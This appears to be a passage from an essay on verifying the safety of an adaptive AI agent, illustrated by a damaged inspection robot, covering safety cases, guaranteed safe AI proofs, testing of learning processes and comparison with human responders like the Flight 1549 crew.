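Extra uncertainty can lower an ordinary risk estimate as easily as raise it, as Ord and colleagues accept, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. A low estimate can still be useful if independent arguments support it. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000, and the total in the first example falls to about one in 90,000. Two world models trained on the same data do not provide independent arguments.

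A good fallback reduces the harm when the model is wrong. If it cuts the chance of failure in that case from 10% to 1%, the overall chance of failure falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A more accurate model of normal operation would not reduce the risk nearly as much.

The assumed 1% is an average over all missions. If a leg has snapped but the model represents it as intact, the model is certainly unsound, and the chance of failure on that mission is about 10%.

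### Safety cases

A safety case breaks the broad claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use into narrower claims that people can check. For the inspection robot, one narrower claim, supported by test results, might be that the robot can lie down within a second of an alarm. OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its training runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that confidence in a powerful AI system should require a quantitative case of this kind. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped reduce the rate to under 0.4% per decade. They also describe fault trees, which calculate a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts. If two backups each fail once in 1,000 uses, for independent reasons, they fail together once in a million uses. But if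 both rely on the same camera, and it fails once in 10,000 uses, joint failure is about 100 times as likely.

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe anyway. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

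In a safety case for a novel emergency, the weakest claim is that the list of hazards is complete, because no test can show that nothing is missing. A better case relies on that claim as little as possible. It could rest instead on the claims that a controller separate from the planner will bring the robot to the ground after any of a wide range of leg faults, and that lying down rarely causes serious harm in this plant. The case would still have to cover gas, but it would no longer depend on the planner's predictions about every way of limping.

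### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to go further and prove claims about an AI system's effects. Their scheme, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it won't. The scheme doesn't require the agent to be interpretable.

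This world model is for checking the agent and need not be the one the agent plans with. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building it by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at Level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3, and models verified against the laws of physics are at Level 4. A proof based on the robot's own learned model would be at Level 1 and could certify a plan that relies on a broken leg.

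A proof can allow for some error, which builds up over a plan much as it does in the simulation lemma. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute, so an error probability of one in 1,000 per step gives a guarantee of only 55% for that minute. To guarantee 99.9%, the error probability has to be below about one in 600,000, and nobody can supply such a figure for an unforeseen fault.

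Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who likes formal verification, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the scheme has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a verification tool to check that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander had no internal bugs that would make it fail, but the tool proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software causes account for about 20% of the total risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

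*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. A safety proof based on that model then covers every temperature in that range. Nora Ammann, who wrote the response and co-wrote the original proposal, also suggests proving safety over short periods and monitoring whether reality still fits the model, so that a backup can take over if it doesn't.

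A sound model of the damaged robot might allow for the leg bearing anywhere from none to all of its normal load. The verifier would then reject any plan that needs the leg, and might be able to prove only that lying down is safe. That result is useful, but widening the ranges further to cover more surprises can leave no plan that the verifier can approve. If the model omits gas, the proof still does not cover the vapour, but an auditor can at least read an explicit model and check whether it includes gas.

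Ammann accepts that the approach fits best where the science is solid and the dynamics are not chaotic, such as in electrical grids. Runtime monitoring is still useful when there is a guarantee, despite one commenter's reply that a real guarantee would make it pointless, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them. If the monitor finds that an assumption is false, the proof no longer applies and safety depends on the backup. Dalrymple and colleagues plan for this in their self-driving car example, where a backup has to meet a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions when the car is outside the scenarios in the main proof.

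Research has since shifted towards software. The UK research agency ARIA (2025), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, stopped selecting a team for one part of its programme on this approach. It also widened its toolkit from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. By May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was focusing on tools and cybersecurity, a change the agency attributes to rapid progress in AI. The case for physical machines remains largely undemonstrated, although the shift does not refute the original idea.

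AI can make proofs much easier to produce, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* envisages fleets of AI agents producing formally verified work. But Ord and colleagues' analysis suggests that proofs would remove only part of the risk of error. They divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. If each part is 99% likely to be right, the argument has about a 3% chance of being flawed. A perfect proof would eliminate calculation errors, but would only reduce that chance to about 2%.

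### Testing the process that produces the policy

Before an emergency, people can test the process by which an agent learns a policy, though not the policy it will learn in that emergency. They can damage many simulated robots, let each one adapt, and check whether the resulting policies are safe. If 300 robots with independently chosen faults all end up with safe policies, then for faults from the same source, the process produces unsafe policies at most about 1% of the time.

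This can replace testing each policy if an average is good enough. A company with many robots on an open floor might accept one bad policy in 100, because an operator can pick up a fallen robot. The result is much weaker evidence about a single robot above the pipes, whose fault may be one that the process handles badly. The testers should also count the harm each robot does while it is learning.

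Repeated updates increase the risk of an unsafe policy. If each update has an independent 1% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one of 50 updates does so is 39%. Tests that always start from the approved policy also don't cover the 50th update, which starts from a policy produced by 49 untested updates. Testers therefore have to run long sequences of updates, including some in which the agent learns from data collected under a bad policy.

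Wang and colleagues warn that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe. A new model can invalidate the alarm limits and safety margins set for the old one. They recommend comparing each new version with the old one on a fixed set of tests, with pass marks chosen in advance, and running it alongside the old version before giving it control.

Only automatic checks are fast enough to use in an emergency. Suppose 5% of new policies are unsafe and an automatic check rejects 90% of the unsafe ones. About 0.5% of the policies it accepts are then unsafe. But if the check runs in the same world model the policy was trained on, it shares that model's mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 5%.

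### The standard for human responders

Nobody demands this kind of proof from people. Airline pilots practise a set list of emergencies in simulators, and they don't have to survive 300 independent surprises to get a licence. In 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it took off from New York. The crew had not trained for losing both engines at such a low altitude, but they landed on the Hudson River and all 155 people on board survived.

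It would be unreasonable to require machines to prove that they can handle every surprise, since no person could. But people trust pilots partly because of their tests and partly because, over decades, pilots have dealt with many emergencies that no one had planned for, and accident investigators have studied the results. A new kind of agent has no such record, and if it keeps retraining, the record it builds may belong to earlier versions.

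A fair comparison would give a person and an agent the same emergency, information and time. Wang and colleagues recommend including human or scripted alternatives under the same conditions where feasible. The Flight 1549 investigation showed that timing can change the result. In a simulator, some pilots got back to an airport when they turned at once, but an attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem failed. An operator who knows that the robot's leg is about to break has the same unfair advantage as the pilots who turned at once.

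Such comparisons also take many trials. If operators cause serious harm in 2% of emergencies and the agent in 1%, a standard test needs about 2,300 trials each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rover has no human operator who can respond in time, so its agent has to do better than a fixed response instead.

Trusting an agent may require stronger evidence than trusting a person with the same failure rate if many machines share the agent's model. If 1,000 operators each have an independent 1% chance of mishandling an emergency, about ten will fail. If 1,000 robots share a model with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the expected number of failures is also ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail.
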